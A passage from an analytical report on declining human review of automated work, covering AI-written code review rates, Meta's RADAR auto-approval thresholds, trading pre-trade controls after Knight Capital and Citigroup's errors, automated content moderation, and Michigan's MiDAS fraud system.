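Reviewers' attention declined similarly in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests as in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests without AI.

The second figure is more surprising. Most of the decline in comments was common to AI-written code and the rest, which suggests that a large volume of AI-written code reduces the attention left for everything else. If reviewers had only become careless about AI-written code, comments on other code should have held steady. AI reviewers may also have taken over some of the commenting, and some of the code counted as human-written could well have involved AI that left no trace.

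AI-assisted pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely to receive any human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few very prolific contributors probably produced it. The review rate was lowest, at under 30%, among what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined a smaller sample of 230 pull requests written by AI agents and accepted by better-known open-source projects in May and June 2026. It shows how common review was in that period, but not whether review was declining. No human reviewer had looked at 44% of the pull requests. The unreviewed share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 67% for Claude Code, although these figures are rough because there were only 230 cases in total. Some of the projects may also have only one active developer, who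 has no colleague to ask for a review.

### The rise in unreviewed changes at Faros's customers

Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, has by far the largest sample. Its 2026 report, *The Acceleration Whiplash*, covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, the report compares the two quarters when developers used AI least with the two when they used it most.

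The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%. Delays this large are expected when queues are close to full capacity, as the queue model in the threshold argument showed. Faros also found a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without review by either a person or an AI agent.

That last figure has circulated widely, but it is a relative rise, so its importance depends on the starting level, which Faros doesn't give alongside it. A 31.3% rise would take the share of changes merged without review from 10% to about 13%, or from 40% to about 53%. It's also unclear whether the share of unreviewed pull requests rose by 31.3% or their number did. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, so if the figure refers to the number, the share rose by only about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%.

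The method compares only two points in time for each team, so it can't show whether the change was gradual. A team that slid from 90% coverage to 87% over two years would look the same as one that held steady and then exempted a whole class of changes at once.

Faros's figures for the consequences are alarming but hard to reconcile. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%, which would suggest a rise of only about a third in incidents per pull request, but Faros reports a rise of 242.7%. The figures may come from different sets of teams, since Faros included any measure for which at least six companies supplied data. Faros also has a commercial reason to draw attention to these problems, and it acknowledges that its findings apply to organisations on its own platform.

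### Meta's adjustable threshold

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Meta employees, describes a shortage of reviewers at the company and a deliberate response to it. Over a year, the average change submitted by a human developer doubled in length and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer was producing roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Meta doesn't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

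Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which lets some changes through without a human reviewer. It first excludes sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules. A model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer reads the code. Changes that fail any check go to a person. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into the codebase.

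The risk threshold is a percentile. At a threshold of 25, only the quarter of changes with the lowest predicted risk can qualify, and Meta at one point raised it to 50. If 1,000 AI-written changes arrive each day, raising the threshold from 25 to 50 immediately increases the number that can pass the risk check from 250 to 500, though other checks then stop some of these. This is the clearest example in software of human review falling in a step inside a single firm.

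Meta's setting differs from the economists' threshold. If Meta recalculates the percentiles as its code evolves, half of the code changes will qualify however safe or dangerous the code becomes. Coverage then stays constant as the AI improves and changes only when a manager changes the setting. Under the all-or-none rule, a better AI system would lower the cheapest level of coverage even if no one changed the policy.

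Meta also uses different thresholds for different kinds of work. The threshold is 50 for trusted automated tasks, 20 for less proven ones, and 5 by default for changes by human authors. Separate parts of the company can choose their own. Coverage across Meta could therefore decline quite smoothly through many small steps, as in the example of firms with different break-even rates.

Changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues present this as a sign of safety, but RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so a low rate is expected even if its review adds nothing. They illustrate the risk model with a case where the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. In that case, sorting alone would give the remaining 90% an incident rate about one-thirteenth that of the risky group. A fairer test would send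 a random sample of qualifying changes to human reviewers and count the problems they find.

### What developers report

Surveys can measure how thoroughly people think they are reading, which logs don't record. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed another 24 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The company is apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work and the fourth was an intern. About 9% of the developers they contacted responded.

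Since colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% had found it easier. Giving a less thorough review than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. But there was no significant change in how often a pull request they had wanted to review went ahead without them, with 19% reporting an increase and 14% a decrease.

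This is close to what the decay view predicts, which is that the review step remains but reviewers read less carefully. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another said that many people rubber-stamp changes.

These results call for caution because only 242 to 317 people answered each question about thoroughness and missed reviews, and they were comparing the present with their memory of a time before AI, which may be years ago. Reading fewer lines can also be a sensible choice. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger matters such as design and purpose, and 78% of those asked about using AI for review thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. The survey didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught, so someone who is dissatisfied with how little they read may still catch more errors than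 they used to.

Using AI to help with review hadn't solved the workload problem either. Developers who did so were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up. Newman and colleagues think this is because people with the most to review turn to AI first, which seems plausible.

A smaller survey suggests that developers sort changes by risk. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from AI agents. However, 63% required an approval or a warning before risky actions, and half required extra human review for high-risk changes. Many of these developers have evidently stopped reading everything but still read the dangerous parts. StrongDM's ban on human code review is unusual in this respect. The Claude Code team, which uses a classifier to decide who must look at a change, is closer to common practice.

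### Why the cost threshold remains untested

None of these companies has published the figures needed to calculate a break-even error rate: the cost of a review, the detection rate and the cost of an escaped error. The best record of coverage comes from He and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the company stopped reviewing some changes because review was no longer worth its cost or because nobody had time. A firm that is short of time should hire reviewers if the reviews are worth more than they cost, but a firm whose error rate is below break-even should not.

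Company averages are also too coarse to settle the question. Coverage of 68% could mean that every team reviews about two thirds of its changes, or that some teams still review everything and others have stopped completely. The second pattern would be much better evidence for a threshold. The data from He and colleagues come from 364 active code repositories. Someone with access to the data could look for repositories where review went from nearly complete to nearly absent within a few weeks, then check what had changed just before.

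Few firms publish their review coverage over time. Meta reported a decline in timely reviews but not its size, and Anthropic hasn't released how many users switched when it changed the default. The firms that do share their records tend to be enthusiastic about AI or to sell something related to it, so they may be unrepresentative. Review in a bank's software department, for example, might look very different.

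### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

If review falls because errors seem to do little harm, a serious failure should bring some of it back. Amazon appeared to provide an example in March 2026, after its shopping site went down for nearly six hours. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by Ars Technica, reported that a briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. It also reported a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

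Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements and that the meeting was a routine weekly review. It also said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki. In its published response, Amazon blamed its systems for letting an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

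According to Fortune, the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion is evidence that some people at Amazon were worried about AI, but it doesn't establish that the sign-off rule was new. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says that engineers "now require" a senior colleague's approval, while *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* says only that they "require" it, which could describe an existing practice. The claim that Amazon returned to human review after the March outages is therefore too strong.

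The evidence is firmer for a new human check at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. Amazon confirms that AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after a December 2025 incident involving Kiro, its AI coding assistant. The company attributes the incident to misconfigured access controls, not AI, and says it had little impact. It says it introduced the requirement to learn from the experience.

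## What happened to checks on orders in automated trading

Delay is a major drawback of checking trading orders. A fast trading firm can miss a trade if its order arrives a fraction of a millisecond late, whereas a code change can usually wait a day for a reviewer. In US share trading, people stopped handling orders one by one as markets became electronic. Some brokers then let clients skip even automatic checks, until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, made those checks compulsory.

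### How an order reaches an exchange

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a fund's trading program sends its orders under the identification code of a broker, who is legally responsible for them. In the usual arrangement, called direct market access, each order passes through the broker's systems, where software can reject it before it reaches the exchange.

In *Assuring Securities Markets that are Fair, Transparent and Efficient*, a speech he gave as an SEC commissioner, Aguilar (2010) recalled that people had routinely negotiated trades by telephone fifteen years earlier. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), average daily trades in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in the first ten months of 2009. The average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268, so less was at stake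 in each one.

Spending five seconds checking each of those 22.1 million trades would take about 4,700 people working without a break throughout the trading day. There were even more orders than trades, because fast traders cancel many orders before they lead to a trade. Even with enough staff, the delay would have ruled out human approval for these traders, since five seconds is roughly 17,000 times as long as an order took on the fastest route to the exchange.

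### Orders that skipped the broker's checks

In sponsored access, a client's orders go to the market under the broker's code but bypass the broker's own systems. Some brokers still used software to filter these orders on the way. Others offered unfiltered, or "naked", access, with no check before the orders reached the market.

Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access* gives typical delays for each route. Lee worked at Aite Group, a consultancy that studied the practice before the ban.

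| Route to the exchange | Typical delay in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Direct market access | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Filtered sponsored access, from computers housed beside the exchange's | 550 to 750 |
| Unfiltered sponsored access | 250 to 350 |

The checks took about 125 microseconds, which was only part of the difference in speed between filtered and unfiltered access, but a firm racing others to the same price had a reason to avoid even that delay. Filtered access also tended to cost more.

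The consultancy Aite estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading in 2009, up from 9% in 2005. Spicer reports in *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading* (Reuters) that Aite relied on trading venues, brokers, technology vendors and trading firms, along with its own estimates. The SEC later cited the 38% estimate when it banned the practice. The true share could have been quite different, but naked access was clearly common.

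Some brokers, including Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial, offered naked access, while others, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, offered only filtered access. This split resembles the pattern that the all-or-none rule predicts for individual firms. Estimates for only two years can't show how smoothly the industry average changed.

Brokers who offered naked access may still have thought checks were useful. Lee reports that supporters of the practice pointed to the broker's investigation of each client before granting access, the client's own pre-trade checks, and post-trade reports. On this account, pre-trade checks had moved from the broker to the client. But a client whose software malfunctioned might also have faulty checks, and the broker could learn of the problem only after the trades.

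Competition also made checks look more expensive to each firm than they were to the market as a whole. Suppose a firm sends 10 million orders a day, and its checks make it lose races to rivals that don't run them, costing it a tenth of a cent per order, or $10,000 a day. Suppose the checks would also prevent one disaster every 10,000 trading days. If that disaster would cost the firm $50 million, the checks save it only $5,000 a day on average, so it drops them. If the disaster would also cost others $100 million, the checks save everyone combined $15,000 a day. And if every rival had to run similar checks, the firm would lose far fewer races because of its own.

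### What the 2010 rule requires

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. To explain the danger, the SEC imagined a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Real errors had already occurred, including one in September 2008 when mistaken orders from a single firm briefly drove Google's share price down 93%.

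The rule requires pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. They must be reasonably designed to stop:

- orders that would take a client or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others
- orders that break rules that apply before a trade, such as a halt in trading, or that involve shares the client may not trade.

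Brokers must also restrict their trading systems to authorised people and send immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff. They must count orders towards the financial limits on entry, because waiting for completed trades could be too late. For strategies that cancel most of their orders, a broker may use a model to estimate how many will trade. This partly answers an objection, reported by Lee, that simple filters can block many harmless orders from high-frequency traders.

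The broker must have "direct and exclusive" control of the checks. It can buy software from an independent supplier, but a client can't provide or adjust the checks on its own orders. A limited exception lets another registered broker handle some regulatory checks if that broker knows the final customer better, but the first broker remains responsible.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work. Its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The SEC estimated that this would take the chief executive about five hours a year.

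Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011. The requirement for pre-trade checks effectively prohibited naked access, according to *Market Access* by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The SEC accepted that the rule would slow some trading and might reduce its volume. It estimated the initial technology cost at about $70 million across 1,375 brokers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

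On August 1, 2012, a year after that deadline, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. The SEC had estimated that the whole industry would spend less than a sixth of that to set up its controls. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

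Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code for this program but missed one of its eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so certain orders activated the old code on that server.

The old code originally stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight moved that function elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the old code. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, which kept sending small orders long after they were filled. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades and built up unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

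Knight checked customers' orders at earlier stages, and those orders were fine. The program that multiplied them ran later, without an adequate check on what it sent to the market. Comparing the orders entering the program with those leaving it could have exposed the problem very quickly.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees later saw a huge position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

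That account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. If the unwanted positions had built up at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. An automatic block could have enforced the limit, but a person could not have reacted in time.

Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began running the old code too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

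The failure shows that a legal requirement doesn't guarantee an effective check. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied with the new market access rule, but it hadn't considered what would happen if this program malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup had more automatic checks in place on May 2, 2022, when one of its London traders wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

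The trader did check the total, but the field they checked relied on a data feed that wasn't working. The system replaced the missing price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, about what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A single pop-up then listed 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK financial firms, 65 were hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, warnings that a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks with one click, then clicked "OK" on a confirmation box showing a remaining value of about $196 billion.

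The table follows the order through the checks.

| Check | Decision made by | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | Software | 58 | $248 billion |
| Warnings and final confirmation | Trader | 0 | $0 |
| Rejection by the trading system | Software | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspension during trading | Software | 242 | $163 billion |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Staff | 0 | $0 |

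The seven rejections were partly luck, since they resulted from missing data and markets closed for a holiday. The trader noticed a strange figure in a separate risk system at 9:07, 11 minutes after placing the order, and cancelled what was left at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the mistake cost Citigroup $48 million.

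The damage would probably have been far worse if the trading program hadn't been spreading the sales over the whole day. In the 14 minutes before the cancellation, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Knight's program had no such delay. A person can stop an automated system in time only if something limits how quickly it does harm.

### Hard blocks and warnings

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken order. They capped orders at $2 billion for each company's shares but set no limit on the basket as a whole, so a basket of 349 companies could contain almost $700 billion of orders without exceeding the value limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have stopped the entire order.

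Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit 11 days after the mistake. It also cut the limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. These limits are still wide, because a hard block at a low threshold would stop genuine large orders. A trader who meant to sell $58 million and typed $580 million would stay under the basket limit, though the single-company limits might block part of the order.

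Warnings are meant for orders that are unusual but could be right. Citigroup's desk had a warning for baskets above $100 million. It appeared on May 2, but at the bottom of the list, and without market data it showed only that the value was unavailable.

Traders may also have learned to ignore the pop-up. After an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader explained that the same kind of pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits, according to the PRA. The test of AI agents' commands found the same habitual approval. Citigroup's auditors had also found in 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override warnings, so the bank had little way of knowing how many errors the warnings caught.

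This one failure doesn't show that warnings are useless, because regulators publish notices about mistakes that get through but not about typing errors that traders correct after seeing a warning. A better test would use the bank's logs to compare how often traders cancelled real mistakes with how often they dismissed warnings about them. The case does show that it's risky to rely on a warning to stop an error large enough to move markets across a continent.

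### What people still do

People now do much of their checking by deciding which orders the software should block. One limit can affect millions of orders, so a badly chosen limit matters more than a bad decision about one trade. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the trigger to 15%, which was probably reasonable at the time. Nobody reviewed it again until after the 2022 mistake, when Citigroup returned it to 5%.

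The PRA found that Citigroup's traders changed a limit in a different system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, but the traders didn't know they needed permission.

Monitoring staff watch for problems that the automatic blocks miss. On May 2, 2022, the team that usually watched Citigroup's internal orders was on leave, and another desk was covering. Within six seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff didn't escalate them. As the market fell, they called other desks and searched the news for an explanation. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

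Monitoring can also fail because the software stops producing alerts. In January 2021, Citigroup asked its technology staff to switch off a check that duplicated one elsewhere. Because of a bug, this also disabled a control against repeated orders. In May, the bank began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. The exchange noticed first, because the disabled control couldn't alert anyone at Citigroup.

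Someone then has to stop the system, and many firms have a kill switch that halts trading and cancels outstanding orders. In the 2021 incident, Citigroup's support staff got approval from a trading desk before cancelling by hand, and by the time they finished, the system had generated more than a million orders. At that rate, each minute spent seeking approval could add 36,000 orders. A firm can shorten this delay by deciding in advance who may stop a system and under what conditions.

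Executives also certify that the controls work, but this review can be nominal too. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar drafting error. The SEC considered the wording an honest mistake. More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate had missed the danger in Knight's order program.

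### European rules and recent inspections

Europe had already prohibited naked access when Aite made its estimate. The detailed European rules for automated trading are now in RTS 6, which Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* identifies as Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589. The regulation requires pre-trade limits, real-time monitoring and a way to cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. The UK kept a version of these rules after leaving the European Union.

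The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined how well ten firms that trade with their own money were following RTS 6. It found that many had improved their governance since the previous review in 2018. It still found material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*. Ten firms are too few to represent the whole industry, and they may differ a lot from a large bank such as Citigroup.

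The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that the regulator also required and obtained formal attestations from two firms. In an attestation, a firm confirms that it is meeting a regulator's demands. An attestation is useful if someone tests the controls before signing it, but without that test the firm could repeat Knight's mistake.

None of these rules requires a person to approve each order. The history of trading therefore supports the replacement view of human review, since software took over checking individual orders and people moved to supervising the software. The threshold view better describes the brokers that dropped automatic checks to save time, although they did so because of competition, not because orders had become safer. The law then required those checks again but left each firm to make them work.

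The remedies after both failures follow the same division between automatic and human checks. Citigroup added or tightened automatic limits. In Knight's case, the SEC concluded that a second technician could have prevented the loss by checking that the new code was on all eight servers. That check would have happened before trading began, when a few extra minutes would have made almost no difference.

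## When review is cut by decision, does it come back?

In US share trading, the regulator made brokers restore automatic checks, but nobody went back to approving each order by hand. Content moderation and public benefits are better tests of whether human review itself returns, because managers there removed it in one step and outsiders later learned about some of the errors. The evidence is also firmer than for Amazon's disputed sign-off rule. YouTube began bringing reviewers back within months of a cut in 2020. Michigan took 22 months to restore human decisions on unemployment fraud, and Australia took more than three years to abandon an automated way of raising welfare debts. Meta is still replacing its reviewers with AI.

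### How moderation software decides what people review

A moderation pipeline usually starts with a classifier that scores how likely each post is to break a rule. The software automatically removes posts that score above an upper cut-off and leaves up those that score below a lower one. People review the uncertain posts in between, and they may also handle appeals and user reports.

The best cut-offs depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose the scores are accurate, so that a post with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of breaking the rules, and suppose reviewers make no mistakes. Removing an acceptable post costs the platform $5, and leaving up a harmful one costs $10. For a post with score s, the average cost of acting without review is:

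cost of removing the post = (1 − s) × $5

cost of leaving it up = s × $10

If review costs $1, it is the cheapest option when both of these costs are above $1, which is true for scores between 0.1 and 0.8. If review costs $2, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.6. At about $3.33, no scores are left in the range, and the software decides everything. Posts with different scores reach the threshold at different times, as the risk classes do in the threshold argument.

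How quickly coverage falls depends on how many posts have scores near the cut-off. The table shows two platforms with 1,000 flagged posts each. On both, people review every flagged post that the software doesn't remove automatically. On the first platform, scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. On the second, 600 of the posts have scores between 0.90 and 0.95.

| Cut-off for automatic removal | Posts people review, even scores | Posts people review, bunched scores |
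|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 300 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 250 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.90 removes 100 posts from review on the first platform and 600 on the second. A manager who doesn't know how the scores are distributed could make a large cut while thinking it was a small adjustment.

Coverage can also drop when nobody changes the cut-off. If a new model scores those 600 bunched posts at 0.96 instead of 0.92, they all bypass human review from the day the platform installs it. This is an improvement if the higher scores are justified. If the model is overconfident, the reviewers who would have noticed no longer see those posts.

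### YouTube sends its reviewers home

YouTube normally used software to find suspicious videos and people to judge them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that every quarter reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that break no rules. So when the pandemic forced the company to send reviewers home in early 2020, it had good reason to expect that software alone would remove many acceptable videos.

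YouTube could flag fewer videos, so that the remaining reviewers could keep up, or let the software remove videos without review. Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos, 600 of which break the rules, and there are only enough reviewers to check 300. If YouTube removes only videos that people have checked, about 420 harmful videos stay up. If it removes the other 700 automatically, no flagged harmful video stays up, but about 280 acceptable ones are removed. With these numbers, automatic removal is better if leaving up a harmful video is more than two thirds as bad as removing an acceptable one.

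YouTube chose automatic removal. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those categories more than tripled. The table combines YouTube's appeal success rates with totals from its transparency reports, as given in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

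| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

This comes close to a natural experiment, because YouTube lost its reviewers to the pandemic rather than to better software. But the rise in removals is less dramatic than it looks. YouTube removed almost 9 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so removals rose about 27% over the year. Lockdowns may also have changed what people uploaded.

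The success rate of appeals is more informative. Users appealed slightly less than 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, as one would expect if the software was removing more acceptable videos. YouTube lost reviewers and began removing a wider range of videos at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

Appeals also give only a minimum count of errors. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals. If 10% of removals had been wrong, there would have been 1.14 million errors, and appeals would have corrected about one in seven. YouTube had decided not to issue strikes (formal penalties against an account) for most videos removed without human review. That was fairer to uploaders, but it probably gave them less reason to appeal and so made errors harder to count.

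By August 2020, as reviewers became able to return, YouTube was assigning them to the areas where they would have the most impact. Review came back only in part, prioritized by risk. Restoring it was unusually easy because YouTube had never decided that review wasn't worth its cost, the reviewers and their procedures still existed, and the company wanted their decisions as training data for its software.

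### Meta's replacement of contract reviewers

Meta cut moderation by choice, not because of an emergency. In January 2025 it dropped its outside fact-checkers and rolled back much of its proactive moderation, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. This mainly changed what Meta enforces. If a platform stops looking for a certain kind of post, reviewers see fewer posts even though software hasn't taken over any of their decisions.

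Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors and more on AI. Those vendors, which include Accenture, supply people who review posts by hand. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said it would introduce the new systems over several years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* says people would keep a large role in appeals and in reports to the police.

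The change seems to have been quick. By June, large language models had taken over half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The report included a forecast that AI would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

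The Financial Times's sources said Meta made the change mainly to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies. If Meta is right, this is an example of the replacement view. The sources' account is closer to the threshold view, except that Meta's need for money changed rather than the error rate. Both motives could have played a part, since a model can be both cheaper and more accurate.

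There is little public evidence of how the change has affected accuracy. The entry *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) in the OECD's AI incident monitor includes an assessment of one news article on the automation. Despite the entry's title, the assessment found no report of actual or plausible harm in that article. This is weak reassurance, because a post removed by mistake is unlikely to make the news. According to heise online, earlier moderation software struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, so those would be sensible places to look for errors.

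Europe should have better records, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to submit their moderation decisions to a public database and to state whether they used automation. But the automated share of decisions is a poor measure of how much people review. Suppose people and software each remove 1,000 posts a day, and the software then starts removing 9,000. The automated share rises from 50% to 90%, although people are reviewing as much as before. The database also covers only posts that a platform acted against, so it can't show how many harmful posts the software missed.

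### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which could accuse people of fraud and collect money from them without any human decision. According to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette), the previous system had required human review of these accusations. One aim of the project was to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff.

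MiDAS was a set of fixed rules, not a learning system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out the steps:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between what an employer and a claimant had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.
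3. MiDAS sent notices of the decision, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal.
4. If there was no appeal, it demanded repayment with a penalty, and could then seize tax refunds. The agency could also take money from the person's wages.

The software had no way to tell whether someone had meant to mislead the agency, which is what distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The following May, an examiner opened a fraud case after her former employer disputed her eligibility. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, but she says she didn't see it. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and added a penalty of $28,380 to an alleged overpayment of $7,095. Nobody had to judge whether she had intended to deceive anyone, even though a person had handled her file.

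A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to let the software recommend decisions and have examiners review them. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it. That would have been safer than no review, but because agreeing would have taken less effort than disagreeing, the review could easily have become nominal.

Fraud accusations rose sharply. Charette says suspected fraud grew fivefold from the average under the old system. The archived news report *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* says fraud cases roughly doubled from 2012. The two figures may measure different things, since an agency can suspect fraud without finding it.

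### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early state review that covered only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Of the 22,427 cases reviewed, 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

A later review covered all 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 where it had referred the case to an investigator.

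The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so these figures don't mean that 85% of people owed nothing. The error was still serious because the finding of intent allowed the agency to add such large penalties.

The 44% figure may make the investigators look worse than they were, because it is the share of their fraud findings that were wrong and leaves out the people they cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 cases referred to them were false accusations, the same share as among the computer's own findings. If they upheld all 15 true cases and 12 of the false ones, 44% of their findings would be wrong, yet they would have cleared about 86% of the people falsely accused. But the computer may have referred stronger cases to them, in which case they cleared a smaller share. Staff who decided cases also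 had to use the same rules as the software, including the one that treated silence as fraud, so they couldn't correct errors that came from those rules.

### Why the agency restored human decisions

The agency had little financial reason to look for these errors. According to Charette, the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. A false finding could bring in money, whereas the break-even formula normally treats an escaped error as a cost to the organisation.

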